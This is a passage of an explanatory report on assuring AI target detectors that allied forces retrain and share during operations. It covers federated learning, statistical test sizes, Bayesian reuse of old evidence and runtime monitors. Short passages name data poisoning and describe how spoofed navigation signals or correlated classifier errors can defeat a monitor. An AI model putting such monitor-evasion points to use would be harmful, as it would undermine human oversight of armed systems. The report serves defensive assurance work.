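# Assurance of AI systems that share data and retrain during multinational military operations

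## How allied forces share data and retrain AI during an operation

Armed forces use image-recognition software to find vehicles and other targets in images from drones. Engineers train the software on labelled examples, and it can fail when the terrain, weather or targets differ from those examples. Allied forces have therefore begun to collect new examples, retrain the software and share the retrained version with one another during exercises.

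At the Army Warfighting Experiment in England in June 2026, Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group described retraining models in the field and rapidly exchanging them with partners as "a real force multiplier" (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). A model is the trained part of an AI system, which turns inputs such as images into outputs such as the label "tank". Field retraining means updating a model with newly collected data during an exercise or operation, instead of at a home laboratory. Model exchange means passing a trained model from one nation to another for use or further training.

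Kwok's partners belong to AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cutting edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed*, Pillar 1 covers Australia's purchase of nuclear-powered submarines and Pillar 2 covers the joint development of other advanced military technology. Under Pillar 2, the three nations have a project agreement on resilient autonomy and AI. In *AUKUS*, an answer to Parliament, the British minister Pollard (2026) said the agreement includes joint development and work to "evaluate and improve the resilience and dependability of autonomous systems". David Nockels, who leads Pillar 2 for Australia, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of the work is classified. The public record consists largely of announcements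 by the governments involved.

### The retraining loop

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), a paper by IBM, university, and British and American defence researchers, divides military machine learning into three phases. In the learning phase, engineers create or adapt a model. In the inferring phase, the model processes new inputs, and in the acting phase, people or machines use its outputs. The results of those actions then feed into the next round of learning. In the field, this cycle involves smaller steps. Forces collect, label and share data, retrain and test the model, distribute and use it, and then collect data again.

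Suppose three allies, nations A, B and C, share a vehicle detector. Nation A trained the original version to recognise tanks, trucks and cars. This week B's drones photographed a type of rocket launcher that the detector cannot recognise. B has a few hundred images of it and wants all three forces to be able to recognise it on their next missions.

B's choices during collection already limit what the new version can learn. B decides where its drones fly, how high and with which camera, so the images show the launcher in one district and in one week's weather. If C then flies over snow, it faces a distribution shift, which means that the model is used in conditions that differ from those of its training or testing. Differences in equipment can also cause a shift. Verma and colleagues give the example of one partner storing surveillance images at low resolution and another at high resolution.

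People then mark each launcher in the images and give it a name. These labels determine what the model will treat as correct. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says that training data partly express the requirements for the system. The choice of categories matters as much as the accuracy of each label. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images. Those labels suit a study of whether a detector finds vehicles at all, but they would be no use to a force that has to tell a tank from a bus. In the example, B chooses the name, and the three allies have to agree on a common list because A's annotators may label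 the same launcher "truck". Dstl suggests having several people label the same images and comparing the results, which costs more.

When B shares with A and C, it decides what may leave its networks, and they decide what to accept. Verma and colleagues propose a data curator, a program that converts formats, renames labels and rejects contributions whose quality or value falls below a threshold. Two reasons for such a filter are data poisoning, which is the deliberate corruption of training data or model updates to make the resulting model err, and ordinary carelessness by a trusted partner.

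Whichever nation has the computers and specialists available does the retraining. Its engineers choose which version of the model to start from, the mix of old and new images, and how long to train. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, most of which serve several classes, so the detector's performance on tanks may change even if nobody changed the tank images. Engineers call it forgetting when a model gets worse at earlier tasks after training on new data.

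The next step is test and evaluation, which means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging them against stated criteria. Testers look for improvement on launchers and for regressions, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. An average score can hide regressions because gains on one class offset losses on another. B must also divide the few hundred launcher images between training and testing. Dstl compares using the same data for both to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. The computer on a drone may store numbers less precisely than the one used for training, so a model that performs well on B's ground computer may perform worse on C's aircraft. The guide advises testing again after every change of data, algorithm or hardware.

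Each ally then decides, under its own national test rules, whether to load the new version. The release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the version in use. If A and B approve quickly and C does not, two versions of the detector will be flying in the same operation, and they may give different results for the same vehicle.

The nation operating the aircraft decides where to send it and how far to rely on the detector. That nation should use the system only within its operating envelope, the stated conditions (place, weather, targets, tasks) for which the nation has approved it. A runtime monitor can help, as a separately checked component that watches the system in use and restricts or stops it when it reaches a limit. For human control, responsible people must also be able to understand, direct and stop the system in time to affect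 the outcome.

Using the models also produces data for retraining them. According to the Australian Department of Defence, repeated cycles of identification and confirmation at the 2026 experiment refined the models and made them better at spotting targets in woodland. Soldiers who confirm detections produce labels with little extra work, but if they review only what the detector flags, they don't see the vehicles it missed, and the next version learns nothing from those misses.

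### What the allies pass to one another

Allies can share training data, trained models or the outputs of those models, and the choice determines how much a recipient can check. In data sharing, as Verma and colleagues describe it, partners send their training data to whichever of them has enough computing power, and that partner trains one model on all of it. A recipient of images can look at them, correct labels and set some aside for its own tests. Data is also shared outside AUKUS. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported in September 2026 that Ukraine had given British companies access to its battlefield data for developing AI drones.

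Raw data are often the hardest thing to obtain. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) lists the obstacles in a coalition: slow satellite links cannot carry large image collections, very sharp images may reveal the quality of a secret sensor, and other data may reveal a camera's location.

Partners who cannot share images can use federated learning, in which each keeps its data at home and trains a model locally, and the partners then exchange and combine their models or updates. (Verma and colleagues also use the term for pooled data.) The usual method averages the models' weights over many rounds, so the partners must all use the same model design and train in step. It works less well when the partners hold different kinds of data. In the example, only B has launcher images, so A and C contribute models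 that have never learned the launcher class. Verma and colleagues call this the missing classes problem and warn that it can significantly reduce accuracy. They suggest exchanging a small number of samples to counter it, but this brings back some of the secrecy problem that federated learning was supposed to avoid. A nation that receives only a model can run it on its own images but cannot see the data used to train it.

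Outputs are the smallest thing to send. An output might be a message that there is a launcher at a certain place, perhaps with a confidence score. Verma and colleagues note that two partners may get different outputs even with the same model if their inputs differ. Without the underlying picture, the recipient cannot check the detection and has to rely on the sender's testing.

These forms overlap in practice. According to the Australian Department of Defence, AUKUS partners ran AI algorithms aboard an Australian patrol aircraft during a July 2025 exercise to process submarine-hunting data from the partners' sonobuoys (floating acoustic sensors). The partners shared live data as well as software.

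### Retraining at home, in the field and during use

*ClickBAIT-v2* (2018), a paper on drones that learn during a mission, describes the usual way to build a detector. Engineers gather a dataset, upload it to a training server, train the model and load the resulting weights onto the device. When this happens at a home laboratory, testers have as much time as the programme allows. Field retraining follows the same steps close to the operation. For example, the British-American AI Toolbox combines data collected by both nations' uncrewed vehicles, labelling, and training on powerful computers that travel with the force, according to Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*.

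In online learning, by contrast, the model changes while in use, with no separate release step. *ClickBAIT-v2* gives the example of a drone that loses track of the person it is following when that person changes clothes. Retraining it through the ordinary sequence would end the mission. In the paper's approach, the user corrects the detector by clicking on the live video, object tracking produces more training data from each click, and the detector trains on that data while it continues to work.

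Official announcements often leave unclear whether models are retrained on the aircraft or on the ground. After a trial at Upavon in England in April 2023, the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* claimed "the live retraining of models in flight". The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* refers to "live collaborative retraining", and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) refers to "live retraining at the edge of models in flight". "Edge" means computing done near the operation, which could be on the aircraft or in a vehicle parked beside the runway.

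Dstl reported that in an earlier trial, on Salisbury Plain in late 2022, the joint team retrained algorithms at the ground station and updated the model while the aircraft were flying. In accounts of later work, the Australian Department of Defence (2024) described a core team on the ground working on the models during a multinational exercise, and the UK government described an AI team that "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms". These accounts don't rule out online learning at Upavon, but the clearest public descriptions are of field retraining with separate versions. Field retraining is better for assurance because a ground team can test a finished version before sending it up, even if it has only minutes, whereas online learning leaves no finished version to test.

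### Assurance and what makes it difficult here

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. It also advises developers to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system fail, and says that anyone who finds none has probably not looked hard enough. Evidence can concern the process, such as how B's staff labelled the images, or the product, such as test scores.

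An assurance case sets this out in writing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For the shared detector, a claim might be that it finds nine out of ten tanks in daylight over open woodland. The evidence would be its score on a set of test images. The argument must give reasons to believe that those images resemble what the drones will meet and that the version tested is the version flown. Richard and colleagues also separate the decision to field a system from testing and evaluation, since the authority that decides must also weigh operational need, cost and schedule. Their paper covers AI agents that plan and use tools and excludes classical machine learning, but they take the structure of the assurance case from general work on assurance,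 and it fits a vehicle detector equally well.

Retraining weakens the argument because it replaces the version that was tested. A tested version 1 thoroughly last year, but once the allies load version 2, those results support a claim about the new version only if someone can show that retraining left the tested behaviour unchanged. Repeating every test would solve this, but a force that retrains between missions may have only hours for work that originally took months.

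Partners may also be unable to inspect parts of the system that others contribute. C may receive version 2 without B's images, the names of the people who labelled them or the full test report. C can rerun its own tests for tanks and trucks, but it cannot independently test the launcher class, the newest part of the model, because the only launcher images belong to B. C therefore depends most on B's word for that class.

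Documentation can narrow this gap. The British-American team wrote model cards, short descriptions of an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses, so that users would know the risks of using it outside its planned use. Barclay and colleagues adapt the bill of lots from manufacturing, which lists the actual batches used in a particular product. A bill of lots for the detector would let C trace a detection back to the model version, and from there to the datasets and suppliers. C could also identify which versions to withdraw if B later discovers a mistake. The design is conceptual, and a record of origin does not by itself show that the data were good.

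### Kinds of evidence

No single source of evidence covers the whole loop. Each kind suits a different question about the shared detector.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | How much can a given number of test images establish about the error rate, and on what assumptions? |
| Laboratory experiments | What happens to the detection of tanks when engineers add the launcher, or when a partner's data contain errors or deliberate corruption? |
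| Studies with operators | Do people notice when a new version errs, and can they intervene in time? |
| Field trials | Can the allies run the loop with real aircraft, crews and radio links, in the place and weather of the trial? |
| Operational records | Which failures have occurred in service, and what did the people involved know at the time? |
| Official rules and audits | What must a force check before release, who answers for the decision, and did the force carry out the checks? |

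## What statistics and proof can establish about a system that keeps changing

Suppose the testers in the example want to claim that the shared detector misses fewer than one tank in a hundred. They can calculate how many trials they need. In each trial, they show the detector a tank and record whether the detector finds it. If the trials are independent and the detector misses with probability p on each one, it finds n tanks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

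A poor detector may pass such a test by luck. To keep that risk at 5%, the testers choose n so that a detector with a miss rate of p would find all n tanks no more than 5% of the time, or (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 the right-hand side is 298.1, so the testers need 299 tanks without a miss. For p = 0.001 it is 2,994.2, so they need 2,995. They need only 29 to support the claim that the detector finds nine tanks out of ten. When p is small, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p, so cutting p to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials.

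Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a detector with a miss rate at or above the 1% limit would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular detector is good, which also depends on how common good detectors are. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail the test about 26% of the time by missing at least one of the 299 tanks. Testers can choose to allow one miss, but they then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

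The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. Hundreds of video frames of one parked tank, for example, amount to little more than one trial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats independence between a self-driving car's successive decisions as approximate at best. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how an assessor can account for doubts about independence in the final claim.

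Retraining breaks the assumption of an unchanged system. The miss rate p belongs to one version, so the count starts again with the next.

| Claimed miss rate | Trials without a miss, one version | The same for ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 290 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 2,990 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 |

If crews can check the detector against 60 tanks a day and engineers retrain it every two days, each version gets at most 120 trials. Even without a miss, 120 trials support only a claim that the version misses no more than 2.5% of tanks, and a longer operation does not improve this. Testers also cannot simply add up the trials of successive versions. Ten versions with 30 trials each make 300, but a tenth version that misses 5% of tanks would still have a 21% chance of completing its own 30 trials without a miss.

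Recorded images ease the problem, because a computer can run 299 stored images through a new version in minutes. Restarting the tests is expensive mainly when the evidence requires flights and crews. But stored images become outdated as the operation moves to new terrain, and they become less useful as a check when engineers use them repeatedly.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

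Measuring the rate of very rare failures takes an impossible number of trials, even for a system that never changes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They added that a failure rate that varies during the mission would require even more testing. Online learning can cause such variation.

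Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by counting the reliability gained from repairs. They used a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's future failure rate from its record of failures and fixes. They fitted the model to six experimental programs and extended the trend to the required reliability. On that trend, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

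Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different argument. If an assessor with no prior opinion watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the assessor's probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 100 hours without failure, the chance of another 100 is only 50%. They also showed diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. As engineers removed faults, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

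A software fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time. The same problem applies to retraining, which can change every weight in the model, whereas a programmer's fix usually changes a few lines.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research organisation concluded that accident-free driving alone takes a very long time to establish that self-driving cars are acceptably safe. Strigini (2025) defends this conclusion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He concedes that the calculation's assumption of an unchanged car in unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but finds it useful as a best case. A safety claim that fails under this assumption will also fail when the car or its conditions change.

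Despite these limits, tests can support useful claims about the detector, because a determined programme could record 299 or even 2,995 tanks. But no realistic number of trials could by itself support a claim that an armed drone will almost never attack a civilian vehicle.

### When old evidence counts for a new version

If the new version is very probably as good as the old one, discarding every old result would be wasteful. Bayesian inference can give those results some weight. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. However, few assessors can defend a complete prior, and an optimistic prior biases the estimated failure rate downward.

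Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao, Salako and others have developed since about 2011, requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The method then calculates the worst result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work through the simplest case. If the old version's failure rate is exactly pA, and the assessor has confidence c that the new version is no worse, then the new version's expected failure rate before testing could be as high as 1 − (1 − pA)c. With an old rate of 1% and 90% confidence, this comes to 10.9%. The figure is so high because the worst-case prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to a version that fails every time.

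Passing a short test makes such a disaster very unlikely. By the same paper's formula for failure-free tests, 20 trials without failure lower the worst-case expectation from 10.9% to about 1.2%, and 100 lower it to just over 1%. Even a force in a hurry should run a small fresh test after each retraining, because it catches a badly broken version with few trials. But most of the remaining assurance comes from the assessor's 90%, and 20 trials cannot distinguish a 1% failure rate from 2%.

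Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, get more from the old evidence by making a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. Under weaker assumptions, a long run of successes by the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one, because evidence that the old version was excellent does not show that its replacement is equally good.

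With unconditional improvement, more experience of the old version raises confidence in the new one, up to a limit:

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of failure-free trials of the new version, p is the failure rate the assessor wants to claim, and ε is a stricter rate that the assessor already has some confidence both versions meet. If φ = 0.9, p = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the new version needs 83 failure-free trials to reach 95% confidence, even after unlimited success by the old one. With no prior evidence, it would need 299, although the comparison is rough because confidence here means a degree of belief, not the error rate of a test. If φ were 0.95, the new version would need no trials at all, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the assessor can justify φ.

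The paper's example of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor with the authority to intervene. The new system then fails unsafely only in cases where the old system would have failed too. Retraining does not guarantee this, because it can introduce regressions. The retrained version may still be better overall, but the assessor needs another reason to believe so.

A good record of earlier updates may justify confidence in the next one. For someone who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful retrainings would justify 92% confidence in the next, and 18 would justify 95%. But the force must have tested each update well enough to know that it succeeded, and the next update must resemble the earlier ones. An update that adds a launcher from a new partner's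 images differs considerably from one that adds more pictures of tanks.

The confidence must also hold however good the old version is, and for retraining it probably does not. If a detector already finds nearly every tank, retraining can improve it only slightly but could make it much worse. Littlewood and Strigini cite similar evidence from large conventional programs, whose reliability levelled off to the point where a further fix was as likely to do harm as good. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues likewise warn that a change meant to improve performance need not improve safety. A force that wants to count trials of the old version therefore has to argue separately that its retraining satisfies their assumption.

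A design change can satisfy the condition for one type of error. If the drone runs the old version beside the new one and reports a vehicle when either detects it, the pair can miss only vehicles that the old version would also have missed, so the old evidence about misses still applies. This doubles the computing and produces the false alarms of both versions. If a false alarm could lead to an attack, the force may prefer to require both versions to agree, which limits false alarms but adds misses.

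The method is better supported when the conditions change but the model stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. Weather and traffic records suggest that difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The paper lists retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

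Old evidence also has to be detailed enough to reuse. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that don't separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Each log entry for a detector failure should at least record which version was running and whether the error was a false alarm or a miss.

### Errors that build up over repeated updates

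A set of stored test images is a fair check the first time engineers use it. If they look at the score, adjust the training and test again, the images begin to influence the model even though it never trains on them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, points out that standard statistical guarantees assume fresh data, but in practice analysts test many models on the same data and report only the best.

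The effect can be large. If 20 candidate versions all find exactly 90% of tanks, their scores on 300 test images will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93% on average, and the engineers who choose it will believe they have gained three points. Real candidates tend to fail on some of the same images, which makes this false gain smaller but does not remove it.

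Fresh images for every test would solve this, but they are scarce in the field. If B sets aside 299 of its launcher images to support a claim of a 1% miss rate, it has almost nothing left for training. If it sets aside 29, the lowest miss rate it can claim is 10%.

Researchers have designed test sets for repeated use. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much an answer reveals about any single record. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method in which analysts explore one part of the data freely and use the other part only to confirm what they found.

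The allies could apply the same principle by letting C hold images that the engineers of A and B never see. C would answer each submission only with "pass" or "fail". Suppose the engineers may submit up to 20 candidates and must stop at the first pass. Every earlier answer is then "fail", which tells them almost nothing about the images. C can use the same set throughout if it accounts for the 20 attempts by allowing each bad candidate a 0.25% chance of passing instead of 5%. For a 1% miss rate, this takes 597 images, about twice the original number. Twenty separate sets of equal strictness would take 11,940.

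If submissions continue after a pass, the engineers learn more from the answers. Twenty pass-or-fail answers can lead them to any of about a million candidates, and a test that covers all of them needs 1,678 images without a miss. Most good versions would fail that test; one with a miss rate of 0.1% would fail about 81% of the time. So C would have to collect still more images and permit a few misses.

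Repeated updating causes a second error, even when each update is tested on new images. Suppose 20 candidate updates are all worse than the permitted limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A force that retrains every day reaches its twentieth update in less than three weeks. The updates that fail do no damage because they are not deployed, but one that passes by luck replaces the version in use.

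The testers can share one 5% allowance among all the updates. With 20 planned updates, each gets 0.25% and must be tested on 597 fresh images without a miss. If nobody knows how long the operation will last, the testers can give update number k an allowance of 5% divided by k(k + 1), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first update then needs 368 images and the twentieth needs 900, so testing becomes more demanding as the operation goes on.

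Sequential tests can save some of this effort. In Abraham Wald's version, developed in the 1940s, testers choose a good miss rate and a bad one in advance, then update the odds between the two after every trial. If the good rate is 0.1%, the bad rate is 1% and the risk of either mistake is about 5%, they accept a version after 326 trials without a miss. Each miss adds roughly 255 trials, and two misses within the first 185 lead to rejection. Testers can often reject a bad version early, and they do not reject a good one for a single miss. They have to set the rules before testing begins, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at a favorable result increases the risk of error. They also still need to divide the 5% allowance among successive updates.

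Small losses can also accumulate. If each version only has to perform about as well as the previous one, 20 updates that each lose half a percentage point take a detector from 90% to 80% without any single result causing alarm. Comparing every candidate with a fixed standard prevents this, as long as the standard still suits the conditions.

### Keeping evidence valid through an update

Engineers can also restrict retraining so that some earlier results still hold. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) presents a method that computes a region of model weights in which the model provably meets a stated performance requirement. If training moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back. With several tasks, the weights must stay where all the regions overlap. For instance, one partner could certify a region for tanks and let another train the model on launchers, provided the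 weights stay in that region.

The guarantee covers only what the requirement describes, so a guarantee about performance on images of tanks in woodland does not cover tanks in snow. Littlewood and Strigini similarly objected that proofs about conventional software concern a formal description, which may not match the real world. Restricting the weights to a region may also prevent the model from learning the launcher well, if the weights that would recognise it lie outside that region.

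Other researchers have looked for ways to limit how much evidence an update invalidates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) criticises certification based on a single snapshot taken before deployment, and proposes that assurance cases record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence so that a contained change requires only local checks. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes evidence records that name the exact version tested, list what the result depends on and carry an expiry date, but has not yet validated the scheme in practice. Both ideas work better for replacing a camera or radio than for retraining. The detector's classes share weights, so retraining on new launcher images may affect every claim on the list.

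A force can collect fresh evidence about a new version before relying on it by running it in shadow mode, which *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) suggests for robots that learn to predict their surroundings. Crews would keep using version 1 while version 2 processed the same live images, and people would then check the images on which the two disagreed. This makes trials realistic and requires few extra resources, but it cannot reveal vehicles that both versions miss. According to the same survey, successful adaptation is no evidence that a system is still safe after an update, and there is still little direct evidence for automatically re-certifying continuously updated systems. This is a strong reason to keep online learning switched off on an armed aircraft during a mission.

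Waiting also carries risk, because version 1 still cannot detect the launcher. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system as it is. A force might reasonably use detections from a poorly tested launcher class as hints for human analysts, but not to direct a weapon.

### What a runtime monitor can guarantee

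A runtime monitor avoids much of the difficulty because its checks need not depend on what the model has learned. Salako and Muhammad describe the usual arrangement for self-driving cars, in which one channel (often a learned one) proposes an action, a checker approves or rejects it, and a simple fallback takes over after a rejection.

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross. The monitor compares the drone's position and velocity with a stored map and orders it to brake early enough to stop before the boundary. At speed v, with a reaction delay d and a braking deceleration a, the drone needs a distance of vd + v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this comes to 60 metres. If the monitor always intervenes at least 60 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and position errors, the drone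 stays inside the geofence, whatever route the model proposes.

A speed limit works similarly. A weapon lockout can be even simpler, such as a switch that keeps the firing circuit open until an authorised person closes it. Nothing the detector learns can change that switch's state if the two are not connected. Evidence about these mechanisms remains valid after retraining, and Richard and colleagues count enforceable constraints like these among the narrower claims that testers can still support for AI agents in military command.

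The guarantees depend on the monitor's sensors, software and brakes. An enemy who feeds the drone false satellite navigation signals can lead it across a geofence while the monitor computes a position inside. The monitor's software may also have faults. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

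Retraining can also change how often the drone's monitor must intervene. Suppose the model heads for the boundary once in 100 missions and the monitor fails once in 10,000 interventions. If the failures are independent, the drone crosses the boundary about once in a million missions. If a new version heads for the boundary once in ten missions, the drone crosses it ten times as often, even with the same monitor. Retraining may also make the monitor less reliable, for example if it relies on the model's confidence scores and the new version produces scores on a different scale. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, therefore recommends testing each updated model together with its monitor and fallback.

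No monitor of this kind can guarantee that an object is an enemy tank. Instruments can measure position and speed and detect whether a switch is open or closed, but deciding whether a shape under a camouflage net is a tank, and whose tank it is, requires interpreting the scene. A monitor that checked the identification would need a second classifier, which would make its own errors.

Disagreement between two classifiers can usefully alert a person, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. If each were wrong about 1% of objects and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one object in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately developed programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose one object in ten is hard, and each classifier independently errs on 10% of the hard objects and on none of the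 rest. Each is still wrong about 1% of objects, but both are wrong about one object in 1,000, ten times as often as in the first case. Two allied models that learned from the same shared images are likely to have even more errors in common.

A monitor can still limit the harm from a wrong identification. It can keep a weapon locked except in an area that commanders believe is free of civilians, but people have to establish that the area is clear and notice when that changes.

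## Laboratory experiments on pooling data and retraining

A detector usually improves with more training data, as long as enough of the added data are correct. Verma and colleagues turn this into a rule for deciding whether to accept a partner's data. Let Q be the number of training items and v the share that is noise, such as a car that someone has labelled "tank". A nation should accept the data if

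Qₙ(1 − vₙ) > Qₒ(1 − vₒ)

where o stands for the nation's old data and n for the new set it would have after pooling. Each side of the inequality counts correct items.

Suppose A has 10,000 images with 5% noise, and adding B's 6,000 would create a pool of 16,000 with 12% noise. The pool would contain 14,080 correct images, compared with 9,500 in A's own set, so A should accept B's images. However, these figures imply that 1,420 of B's 6,000 images, or about 24%, are wrong.

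The rule tolerates so much noise because Verma and colleagues treat learning as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set. In their approximation, a model's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is 1 − C₀e^(−2Q(1 − v)), where C₀ depends on the task. A wrong image is treated as a wasted draw that does no further harm. If only 100 of B's 6,000 images were correct, the pool would be 40% noise, but it would contain 9,600 correct images and the rule would still favour accepting B's images. Verma and colleagues restrict the result to data with little noise, so a force that uses the rule also needs a limit on noise. It should also remove duplicates before counting, because if all of B's correct images repeated A's, pooling would add only errors.

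The rule also treats all correct images as equally useful. It therefore ranks B's 300 launcher images below 400 more images of tanks, although only the launcher images can teach the model a new class. Verma and colleagues propose checking whether offered data are consistent with data the nation has already accepted, but launcher images could fail such a check simply because they are new.

Pooling is also difficult when data sets are labelled differently. *FedRS-Bench* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined eight collections of satellite and aerial images that used different categories. It reduced these to 15 common categories, merging "Farmland", "Annual Crop" and "Permanent Crop", for example, into "Agriculture". This works when users need only the broad category. But if A's annotators have labelled launchers "truck", renaming categories cannot separate them from real trucks, and someone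 has to look at the images again. Each nation may find almost no errors in its own set by its own definitions, but the pooled set will train the model to call the same type of vehicle both a truck and a launcher.

The sensors also differ in resolution. One of the eight collections has a resolution of 10 metres per pixel and another 0.3 metres, so a tank hull about seven metres long would span less than one pixel in the first and more than 20 in the second. Zhao and colleagues resized all images to 64 by 64 pixels so that one model could process them, but resizing cannot restore missing detail.

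The allies would learn more by training two versions, one with the partner's data and one without, and comparing them class by class on images that neither has used. This takes longer than applying a formula, but it measures the effect that the formula is meant to predict.

### Averaging models instead of pooling images

The usual method of federated learning, called federated averaging, works in rounds:

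1. A server sends the same model to A, B and C.
2. Each nation trains its copy on its own images for a fixed number of passes.
3. Each nation sends the new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages each weight across the three copies, giving more influence to nations with more images.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

If A, B and C train on 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, and a weight ends up at 0.20 in A's copy, 0.50 in B's and 0.80 in C's, its new shared value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35.

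A value of 0.35 may suit none of the three nations' images. The weights that give the fewest errors on one partner's images can give many errors on another's, so local training moves the copies' weights in different directions. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset*, Seo, Catak and Rong (2025) attribute most of the accuracy lost when partners' data differ to this kind of conflict.

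Contributors with little data also have little influence. If B contributed only its 300 launcher images, out of 10,000 images in total, its copy would make up 3% of the average.

### How much accuracy unlike partners lose

The experiment closest to the shared detector is in *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) by Sherpa.ai, a company testing its own federated learning platform. The company divided drone images of seven military classes, including tanks and rocket launchers, among four simulated drones, each with a different mix. It measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The best detector averaged 0.47 over ten runs when each drone trained alone, 0.71 with federated averaging and 0.73 with pooled images, and federation improved the results for every class.

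This is good evidence that averaging can work for military drone images, but the conditions were favourable because all the images came from one collection with one set of labels. Each drone also had only a share of the images, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the variety in the partners' data from the benefit of having more data.

Zhao and colleagues used a harder test, with 135 participants. Each held between 114 and 1,559 images from a single source, and many had examples of only seven or eight of the 15 categories. Federated averaging again did far better than training alone, but it scored 17 percentage points lower than pooled training. Training alone scored low partly because of the missing categories, since a participant without forest images could not learn to recognise forests.

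Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, varied the difference between partners in controlled steps. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, among 30 participants and measured how much the mixes of categories differed with the Hellinger distance:

H = √(Σ(√p − √q)²) / √2

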